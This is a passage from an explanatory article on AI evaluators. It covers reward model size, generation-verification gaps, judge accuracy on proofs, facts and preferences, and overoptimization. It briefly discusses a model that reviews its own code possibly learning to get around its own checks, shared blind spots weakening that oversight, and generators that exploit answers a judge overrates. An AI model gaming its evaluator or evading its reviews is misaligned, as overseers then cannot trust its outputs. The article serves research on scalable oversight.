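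Meta's larger reward models were more accurate than its smaller ones when trained on similar amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising as the data grew. But on Meta's own test of helpfulness, the final reward model agreed with the human annotators on only 63.2% of pairs. It agreed on 80.7% of the pairs where annotators thought one answer was significantly better, and on 54.7%, not much more than chance, where they saw hardly any difference. GPT-4, which was only told to choose the better answer, agreed on 58.6% of all pairs. Training on the right labels therefore helped more than GPT-4's general ability did, although the test favoured Meta's model because the test labels came from the same annotation project as the model's training data.

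Published accounts differ on how large the reward model usually is relative to the generator. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as usually much smaller, while Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) write in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that reward models at least as complex as the generator are common practice. Practice may have changed between InstructGPT and 2025, or the two papers may describe different parts of the field.

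Recent evaluators vary widely in size, and some are the same size as the generator. OpenAI's Codex both writes and reviews code, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the same underlying model does both tasks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) pairs judges of 4 billion parameters with a generator of the same size. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) compares three sizes of judge for short stories and chooses the one with 32 billion parameters, because the versions with 7 and 14 billion levelled off at less than half its score during training. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) uses a general vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, without extra training, to judge whether a robot has completed a real-world task. Models that control robots are often small, so in that field the judge can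 be much larger than the generator.

### Enlarging one model at a time

In the most frequently cited experiment on relative size, Cobbe and colleagues paired generators and verifiers of different sizes on their grade-school arithmetic problems. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. The verifier remained very useful even when it was much smaller than the generator. The researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of a bad solution rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

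The comparison is less informative about verification than it looks, because a verifier can only choose among the answers the generator produces. Suppose a small generator solves a hard problem on 0.1% of its attempts. The chance that 100 samples contain a right answer is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, so even a perfect verifier would fail about nine times in ten. If a larger generator solves the same problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance rises to about 87%, whereas enlarging only the verifier would leave it at about 10%.

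Other results in the same paper suggest that an evaluator benefits from having the generator's abilities. The verifiers improved when they also learned to write solutions, and they did slightly better when they started as copies of the trained generator rather than of the original language model. The verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than those with 6 billion to beat a generator working alone. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved as the number of sampled answers per problem rose to about 400 and then got worse, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the verifier rates highly.

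*TinyGSM* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion on the same set of arithmetic problems. Its generators and verifiers were small, with between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters each. The best system, a 1.3-billion-parameter generator with a verifier, solved 81.5% of the problems. The paper suggests that when a fixed number of parameters is divided between the two models, enlarging the verifier may help more than enlarging the generator. This surprised the researchers, who had expected verification to be the easier task.

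One possible explanation is that the TinyGSM generators had learned from many solutions written by GPT-3.5. Their samples would then have contained a right answer for most problems, and picking it out would have been harder than generating it. If so, no single ratio of generator size to evaluator size is best, and a developer gains most by enlarging whichever model limits the pair's performance.

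### Learning the rule before the behaviour

A judge can also be worth training when it is no larger than the generator and has learned from exactly the same data. A developer who has collected human preferences can train the generator on them directly, by making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). Or the developer can train a reward model on the preferences and then train the generator against the reward model. The second method usually gives better results in practice, which puzzled Swamy and colleagues because the reward model learns only from the same preferences and the generator's new samples contain no new human judgements. They prove that if the two models can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the best solution at each stage, both methods lead to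 the same generator.

The team reproduced this on a summarization task with Pythia, a family of open language models. Both routes used the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm. On the longer route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from direct training. The longer route even improved a generator already trained directly on the same preferences.

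Their explanation is that the rule for judging may be simpler than the behaviour it judges. For example, a model learning to judge routes through a maze only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a model learning to walk the maze has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If the rule is simpler, and if neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, the preference data will determine the rule before they determine the behaviour. The second stage then only has to search among behaviours that are best under some simple rule. On this account, the important difference is in the complexity of what the two networks have to learn, which can be large even if both have the same number of parameters.

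Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways:

- **Changing the reward model's size.** If the rule is simple, a small reward model should be able to learn it. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries almost exactly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no discernible gain.
- **Making the behaviour simpler.** When the summaries were only two words long, writing one was hardly more complex than judging one. The longer route then raised the rate at which GPT-4o preferred the summaries by about one percentage point at most, compared with 10 to 12 points for ordinary summaries.
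- **Making the rule more complicated.** The team replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A judge can apply this measure only if it has effectively memorised the reference for each text, and a model that has memorised the reference can simply write it out. The longer route brought no improvement, although another round of direct training brought a little, so the generator hadn't reached its limit.

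They also found evidence against several rival explanations. For instance, nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, but it should have helped further if the extra samples worked simply by making the training problem easier.

The tests fit the explanation well but don't prove it. Two-word summaries leave little room for one to be better than another, so any training method might have shown a smaller advantage there. Reward models of different sizes might also perform alike because errors in the preference data limit them all. Meta found that larger reward models are more accurate, but this doesn't directly contradict the result, because Meta measured agreement with people on pairs of answers and Swamy's team measured the quality of the summaries that the reward model picked. Still, a single task is limited evidence that judges can generally be small. Swamy's team predicts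 that the longer route will have an even greater advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, but didn't test this. People who think that judging a plan takes the same work as making it would predict the reverse, because the rule would then be about as complex as the behaviour.

### A model that can check but not produce

A language model can serve as a reward model without any new layer. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists this implicit kind alongside those that output a number and those that write a critique. The implicit reward is

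r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where x is the request, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to writing y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before training, and β is a fixed positive number that sets the scale. The logarithm is the natural one. An answer that has become twice as probable gets a reward of about 0.69β, and an answer whose probability hasn't changed gets zero. DPO trains a reward of this kind, so the generator it produces is also a judge.

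*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise right answers without learning to produce them, even though raising an answer's implicit reward means making the model more likely to write that answer. Implicit reward models tend to rank new answers less accurately than ordinary reward models built from the same language model and trained on the same data, but this is not because they must learn to produce right answers first.

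They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Their theorem is that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if, for every request,

probability of a correct answer after training ≤ probability before training × e^(δ/β).

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question correctly, and that β = 1 and δ = 2. We multiply the probability of each correct answer by e² (about 7.39), leave the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged, and then divide everything by 1.0000064 so the probabilities sum to 1. The reward of every correct answer is now exactly 2 higher than that of every wrong one, so the model always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. But it has hardly changed as a generator. Its chance of answering correctly has risen from 1 to 7.4 in a million, so it would still need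 about 135,000 attempts on average to produce a correct answer.

The bound is uninformative when the margin is many times larger than β. With β = 0.1 and the same margin of 2, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and the bound allows any probability. But a verifier can rank answers correctly with any positive margin, however small, and with β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2 the factor is 7.39 again. More importantly, the theorem shows only that such a verifier exists. Training might not find it, and a network of a given size might not be able to compute it.

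Razin and colleagues therefore trained an implicit reward model and an ordinary one on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained both from Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. Each training example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, only one of which was a valid route. On new networks, the implicit model chose the valid route 99.3% of the time and the ordinary model 98.0%. When the team prompted the implicit model to write a route, it never produced a valid one, even for the networks it had trained on.

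A model with a billion parameters could therefore check routes almost perfectly, even though a model of that size couldn't solve the problem at all. The Hamiltonian cycle problem favours checking because it is in NP and the route is its own certificate, so the judge only has to confirm that each point in the list connects to the next. The experiment doesn't show that a small model could judge an essay or a business plan, for which nobody has an equally simple test.

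If implicit reward models don't have to learn to generate, something else must make them less accurate. According to the paper, they depend too much on exact wording. In one experiment, the team trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four phrasings of each, and then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary reward models ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the rewards of new phrasings in the wrong direction. An ordinary reward model computes its reward from the network's internal state, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of particular tokens. When the subject matter changed instead, for example from chat to mathematics or code, implicit models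 did as well as ordinary ones or better.

This conflicts with part of the account by Swamy and colleagues, who had also found that implicit reward models were less accurate. They argued that a judge which scores an answer token by token is in effect learning the generator's behaviour, which is the harder task. The Hamiltonian cycle result is evidence against that as a general explanation, but it doesn't affect their evidence that training a separate judge first improves the generator. In both papers, judges of the same size that learned from the same data differed widely in accuracy, so a judge's parameter count alone is a poor guide to its quality.

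### Judges that reason before scoring

Because an ordinary reward model reads an answer only once, it can't look harder at a suspicious step. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, removed this limit by training judges to write. In the simplest version, the judge reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question of whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token. In the fuller version, the judge first writes out a check of the solution and then answers yes or no. Since any one check may contain a mistake, the judge writes K separate checks, usually 32, and the final score is the average:

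score = (1/K) × the sum over all K checks of P("Yes" after that check).

In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. He pays $10 a month for Netflix, and $10 each for two others, less 20% for buying them together. The solution treats $10 as the price of both, so it counts $8 for the pair instead of $16 and gives his saving as $42 instead of $34. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated the price of the pair, found the discrepancy, and gave it 0.0015. On a harder problem about the equation of a line, the solution contained an algebra slip, and the ordinary verifier gave it 0.827 while the reasoning judge gave it 0.438. The judge's score was correctly below one half, but many of its checks must have missed the slip.

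The team trained the fuller version on example checks of solutions to grade-school problems. A language model wrote these checks while looking at a correct reference solution, and the team kept the ones that reached the right verdict. The reference was necessary because a model that guesses yes or no is right half the time, so a correct verdict alone doesn't show that the check was sound. The finished judge works without a reference. When a judge with 9 billion parameters chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The judges also improved more with size than ordinary verifiers did.

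Having a judge reason before it answers is a second way to strengthen it without enlarging it, but this doesn't always produce a better training signal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares 4-billion-parameter judges that reason first with judges of the same size that answer at once. Each judge was used to train a generator, which was then rated on a chess-style Elo scale. With off-the-shelf judges, the generator trained against the reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating. With judges that had been trained in judging, the generator trained against the judge that answered at once peaked higher, at 961 compared with 803. In a separate experiment, the judge that was most accurate on a fixed test didn't produce the best generator.

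How well a judge performs also depends on what it can see. The OpenAI reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can read the whole code base and run programs. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the rest of the code and run it, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

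Because the reviewer and the generator are the same model, OpenAI expects them to improve together. It can't directly measure whether the model has learned to get around its own checks, so it tracks how often people act on the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a further change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. OpenAI takes the similarity as a sign that oversight isn't weakening much. But the reviewer has the generator's knowledge and probably some of its blind spots, and these figures don't count bugs that the model writes and then misses in review, because those bugs produce no comment.

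### The cost of judging every sample

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator must score every answer the generator produces, so the computation it uses grows with the length of the run. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Writing an answer and then training on it therefore takes about eight operations per parameter per token. The table shows how much computation various evaluators would add.

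| Judge | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 6 billion parameters, for a generator with 175 billion | about 1% |
| Reward model as large as the generator | 25% |
| Judge as large as the generator, writing one check twice as long as the answer | 75% |
| The same judge writing 32 such checks | about 1,600% |

These figures leave out the value function, which in a system like InstructGPT's is another network as large as the reward model and needs training throughout the run. This is one reason why a full-size reward model was less attractive than the second row suggests. The figures also understate the time a reasoning judge takes, because a model can read a finished answer all at once but has to write its own text one token at a time. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's method of spreading the model over many machines during training worked well for single passes but made generation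 about 20 times slower, until the engineers gathered the weights on each machine beforehand.

By this estimate, a full-size reward model takes a manageable amount of computation, and most of the computation in evaluation comes from reasoning. A judge with a tenth of the generator's parameters that wrote 32 checks of every answer would need more than six times as much computation as a full-size reward model that writes nothing.

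*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trains a generator against a reasoning judge for 90 steps, a short run by the standards of commercial training. Each step has 512 requests with 8 answers per request, which makes 368,640 answers in total. The story judge in *Rewarding Creativity* writes between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens per verdict. At 2,000 tokens per verdict, judging every answer once would take about 740 million tokens, and judging each one 32 times would take nearly 24 billion.

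Developers can save compute by letting the evaluator use fewer tokens. Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens their reviewer could use and measured how many known bugs it still found. With a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious bugs, and additional tokens mostly reduced false alarms. OpenAI can tolerate false alarms in the checks it uses during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more, so a reviewer with few tokens may work well there. However, the test favored the reviewer because it included only bugs that an earlier automated reviewer had found and people had confirmed, which left out any that such reviewers tend to miss. As the token limit shrank, the reviewer's performance also fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code, which matters because all the code an evaluator checks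 in a training run comes from the model.

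## How well do models judge answers they could not produce?

In 2024 some optimists about AI alignment argued that the ability to judge outcomes carries over to new situations more easily than the ability to bring them about. Language models learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text, because people write about values constantly, and adding a small layer to a language model is enough to make a working reward model. The layer's small size is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the reward model's ability comes from the underlying language model. Children also seem to know when something has gone wrong long before they can fix it. An evaluator that is unsure can give a low score as a precaution, while a generator that is unsure still has to do something.

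A year earlier, Peter West and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023). People usually understand something before they can produce it, so almost anyone who can write a good summary can recognise one. West's team suspected that this order doesn't hold for generative models, because training teaches them to reproduce expert-like output directly. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, asking the models to write a response to each task and, separately, to choose the right one from several candidates. At least one of the models did better than people at writing and worse than people at choosing on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both models did so on seven.

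On a summarization task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the other candidates were off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy was high in both cases.

The two claims can both be true, because the optimists compared a model's judging with its own generating, while West's team compared models with people. A model can choose better than it writes and still choose worse than a person who writes equally well. In the study's image experiments, models were more accurate at choosing than at generating. GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer measurements also depend heavily on how subtle the mistakes are.

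### How much a model gains from checking its own work

It is tempting to measure the gap by subtracting a model's score at answering from its score at checking. But guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right and almost no open questions, so the difference can look large for a judge that knows nothing. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that checking brings. A generator f writes many answers, a judge g scores them, and the answers with low scores are thrown away. Then

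gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J is average true quality, which for questions with an answer key is the share of answers that are right. The judge's score is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The generator's answers after this weighting are f[w(û_g)].

The judge from the first section accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. This raised the share of right answers from 10% overall to 50% among those it accepted, a gap of 40 percentage points. A judge that accepts everything has a gap of zero, even though its verdicts would be correct 99% of the time on a generator that is right 99% of the time.

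That generator also leaves a perfect judge only one point to gain, and its remaining mistakes are probably hard to see. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible there, and then averages over the questions:

relative gap = average of (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before).

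In the example, the relative gap is 40/90, or about 44%.

The team measured both quantities on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, before any training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two sets of mathematics problems and checked each answer once. With some ways of checking, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The trend was clearest when the judge reasoned before giving a mark out of ten. The researchers conjecture that the relative gap grows with the logarithm of the computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same number of points within a model family. They found no such trend in the absolute gap. The smallest models mostly gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

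On factual questions, models of every size gained almost nothing from filtering answers by their own verdicts. Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact cannot use it to check an answer.

The Sudoku results were more surprising, since Sudoku is the standard example of a puzzle that is easy to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. Checking raised the share solved by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but it didn't help the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that small models have seen many worked checks of arithmetic during training but few of Sudoku. They offered this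 explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

The gain also shrinks with repetition. When the team repeatedly trained models on answers that had passed the models' own checks, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the judge had been discarding rare but correct answers.

A model's verdicts can also conflict with what it writes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) give the example of Gemma-2-2B, a small model that completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. They compared how likely the model was to write each candidate answer with how likely it was to accept it. The correlation was 0.76 for categories like this one but only 0.19 for correct answers to trivia questions. Training the model's verdicts to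 follow its writing raised the trivia figure to 0.57, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. Making a model consistent with itself can therefore make it a worse judge. A judge that always agreed with its generator would be a poor filter, because it would approve the generator's mistakes.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and judge, the gain grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined this in more detail with 15 models, each used as both generator and judge, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each judge reasoned about a solution without seeing the problem's answer key, then ruled it correct or incorrect. The team recorded separately how often each judge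 accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

The strength of the generator mainly affected how often judges rejected wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by the weak generator Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the difference can't be explained by the weak generator failing on easier problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

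The researchers think this happens because weak generators contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so its solution looks sound. They had another model search the solutions for surface errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, because a judge that accepted a strong generator's correct answer would seem to have missed an error if the key was wrong.

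These figures show why a judge's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of right answers from either generator, and the weak generator is right 50% of the time and the strong one 90%.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right before checking | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 68% | 17% |
| Judge's verdicts that are correct | about 82% | about 87% |
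| Accepted answers that are right | about 75% | about 91% |
| Gain from checking | about 25 points | about 1 point |

The judge's accuracy goes up even though the judge has become nearly useless, because most of the strong generator's answers are right. A judge that accepted every answer would score 90%. A developer who keeps the same judge while the generator improves could see the judge's accuracy rise and not notice that it catches a shrinking share of the mistakes.

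As problems became harder, judges accepted fewer right answers, but the rate at which they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou's team found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, the judge's own solution is more often wrong, and the judge then rejects right answers that don't match it. In the hard group, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

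Models that solve more problems are generally better judges, but this too depends on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, averaged over right and wrong answers so that guessing scores 50%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, stronger judges did hardly any better than weak ones.

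Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o as a judge with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The small judge did nearly as well as the large one on very easy problems, very hard problems, and answers from strong generators, but in these cases neither judge improved the results by more than about 10 percentage points. Checking helped most when the generator was fairly weak. On one group of problems, using GPT-4o as the judge narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

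### Checking proofs line by line

Zhou's study counted an answer as right if its final result matched the key. A proof has no final result to match, so a judge has to examine every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for some of the hardest problems that school and university students attempt. They took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, followed from an earlier mistake, or relied on a result without justifying it. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were right throughout.

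The team then had 29 models judge these steps. They published two averages for each judge, from which we can work out how many correct steps it accepted and how many wrong ones it caught.

| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

All five models accepted nearly every right step, so they differed almost entirely in how many mistakes they caught. Llama-3.3-70B approved nine in ten wrong steps, although it had done reasonably well on an older test with easier problems and weaker generators. Specialised step-by-step verifiers had the same problem. The one that did best on the older test scored 78 out of 100 on that test for finding the first mistake in a solution, but 37 on the new test.

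In one typical failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one value. The human grader objected, but a fairly strong open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics were generally better judges, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum of that ability to check such work.

A more hopeful result from the same study is that, on all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had earlier got right when solving the problem. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

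That comparison overstates how well models check relative to how well they solve. If a model gets 58% of its steps right and then approves every one of them, its verdicts are also correct on 58% of the steps, even though it has checked nothing. If it approves 98% of the right steps but catches only a fifth of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct on about 65%, so it seems to check better than it solves. The result does show that models can find some of the mistakes in their own proofs. But it is poor evidence that a weaker judge would be enough, and the differences between the judges in the table suggest that it would not be.

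Letting a judge reason for longer helped. On a score that combines the two rates in the table, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, probably because the checks missed the same errors each time.

### Judges that don't know the answer

A judge might prefer an answer because it is better written. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to rule this out. It uses difficult questions with known answers that GPT-4o, over several attempts, got right sometimes and wrong other times. It pairs a right answer with a wrong one, giving 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped,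 and received no credit if its two verdicts conflicted.

Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing when judging pairs of answers. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that reward models chose the right answer in 59% to 64% of the pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training improved one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by 14%.

GPT-4o's poor result is partly due to the test's design. Tan and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer reliably, on the theory that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They acknowledge that this may make the test harder for GPT-4o than for other models. The result supports their theory, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o judges correctly across ordinary questions.

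*No Free Labels*, a 2025 study by Michael Krumdick and colleagues, looked more directly at the judge's own knowledge. The researchers collected 1,200 model answers that people had marked, including answers to a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the study, judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. When given a good human-written reference answer, the judges agreed with the human markers much more often and favored their own answers less.

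Giving the judge a reference answer is useful for grading an exam, but it is limited as a method of supervision because nobody can write a reference for a question that no person can answer. When a reference does exist, whoever wrote it has already done the hardest part of the judge's work.

A reference can also make a judge less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an experiment in which models looked for errors in summaries of articles, with a human-written summary as the reference. Judges that saw the reference tended to mark correct sentences as wrong. An article has many good summaries, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. A judge that saw the reference in place of the article scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a judge that saw neither. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference helped, and judges rarely marked a correct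 answer as wrong, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many.

Developers can also try to correct a judge's biases statistically. They collect human labels on a small sample of answers, measure how the judge's verdicts differ from those labels, and adjust its verdicts on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers are usually in this situation when they have just built a model that may be better than every available judge. The limit applies to measuring how good a model is, so it doesn't rule out using a weak judge to pick out better answers.

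### What makes an answer checkable

The studies so far disagree partly because their tasks are checkable for different reasons. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap appears where finding a solution takes more work than confirming it, as with Sudoku. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. An aesthetic gap appears where people or models can recognise quality they can't produce or explain. Plans, which have no outcome yet, don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

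The answer to a computational task contains most of what a judge needs to check it, provided the judge has the skill to work through it, but a factual answer contains no evidence, so the judge must have learned the fact. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the facts. With enough training, most of them could do both, and the gap closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

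Large commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share-index prices, which many sources repeat, basketball scores, which fewer do, and winning lottery numbers, which hardly any do. The models could both recall and recognise the best-known facts, only recognise somewhat more obscure ones, and do neither with the most obscure. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. At those rates, if it judged one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the incorrect one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

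Song and colleagues found that checking did not help on trivia, which seems to contradict this result. Their models were older and smaller, but the more important difference is probably the source of the wrong answers. Davidson's team supplied them, whereas Song's models judged their own. A model that wrongly believes a game ended 98–91 may correctly reject a false score of 105–87 that somebody else proposes, but it will probably accept 98–91 after writing it. A judge is therefore more useful on factual questions when it makes different mistakes from the generator, which is less likely if both began as the same model.

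Models also have trouble judging answers when facts change. After Davidson's team trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted both. The new training text did not include the fact that the old answer was now false, and real news seldom includes this either. The commercial models showed slight signs of the same problem. When asked which song held a given place in the American music charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A judge with this weakness would tend to accept outdated answers.

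More reasoning didn't improve the models' overall accuracy in checking facts, although it had helped judges to check proofs. Longer reasoning can reveal a faulty step but can't supply a fact the model never learned. Smaller versions of the commercial models, trained to imitate the larger ones, lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. A developer who chooses a small judge to save money may therefore lose accuracy mainly in catching mistakes.

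When quality is a matter of preference, researchers have to decide whose judgments to use as the standard. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts to rank models as writers and as judges, and the two rankings were also highly correlated (0.94) on a more varied set of requests. Based on this result, they built a test that rates models only by how well they judge. This test and a separate test of instruction following together ranked 23 models almost as human voters did on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers, with a correlation of 0.94.

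This is good evidence that better writers tend to be better judges, and the agreement with human voters makes it less likely that the pattern is only a quirk of GPT-4o. But the two rankings could agree perfectly even if judging barely improved, for example if three models wrote good answers 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and judged correctly 55%, 56% and 57% of the time. The correlations also fell considerably when the researchers put back the comparisons on which GPT-4o had contradicted itself. Those probably include the pairs closest in quality, which a judge of strong generators would see most often.

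Without a simple answer key, grading expert work can require both knowledge of the field and the standard of quality its specialists share. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. Three models took the exam, and a committee of experienced members and judges assessed the results. Another language model also graded the work, and its marks differed substantially from the committee's. The three models had scored only 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the committee expected more than 90%. Models at that level may well lack the legal knowledge to grade the written part, so the results don't show whether a judge that knew the law would have agreed with the committee about what makes a good answer.

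## What happens when the generator is trained to please the evaluator?

The judges in the previous section mostly read answers from generators that had not been trained against them. Training a generator against a judge makes high-scoring answers more common, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in 10,000. A test on 1,000 answers would include no such answer about nine times in ten. A training run that scores 368,640 answers, like the short one described earlier, would include about 37, and each would train the generator to write more like it. Beyond some point, raising the judge's score stops improving true quality or starts to lower it, which researchers call overoptimization.

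### The best of 100 samples

The effect is easiest to calculate when the evaluator only picks the best of several answers. Measure both the score and the true quality in standard deviations from the generator's average, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × luck,

where luck is a standard normal variable unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score doesn't favour lucky answers, so the winner's luck averages zero. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this step to prove that the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected highest score. With a correlation of 0.5, the numbers are:

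| Samples | Expected highest score | Expected quality of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

If an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with actual quality, the highest-scoring of 100 samples will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average but be only about 1.25 standard deviations better in actual quality. A perfect evaluator would have gained the full 2.5. To match that, the weaker evaluator would have to choose among about two million samples.

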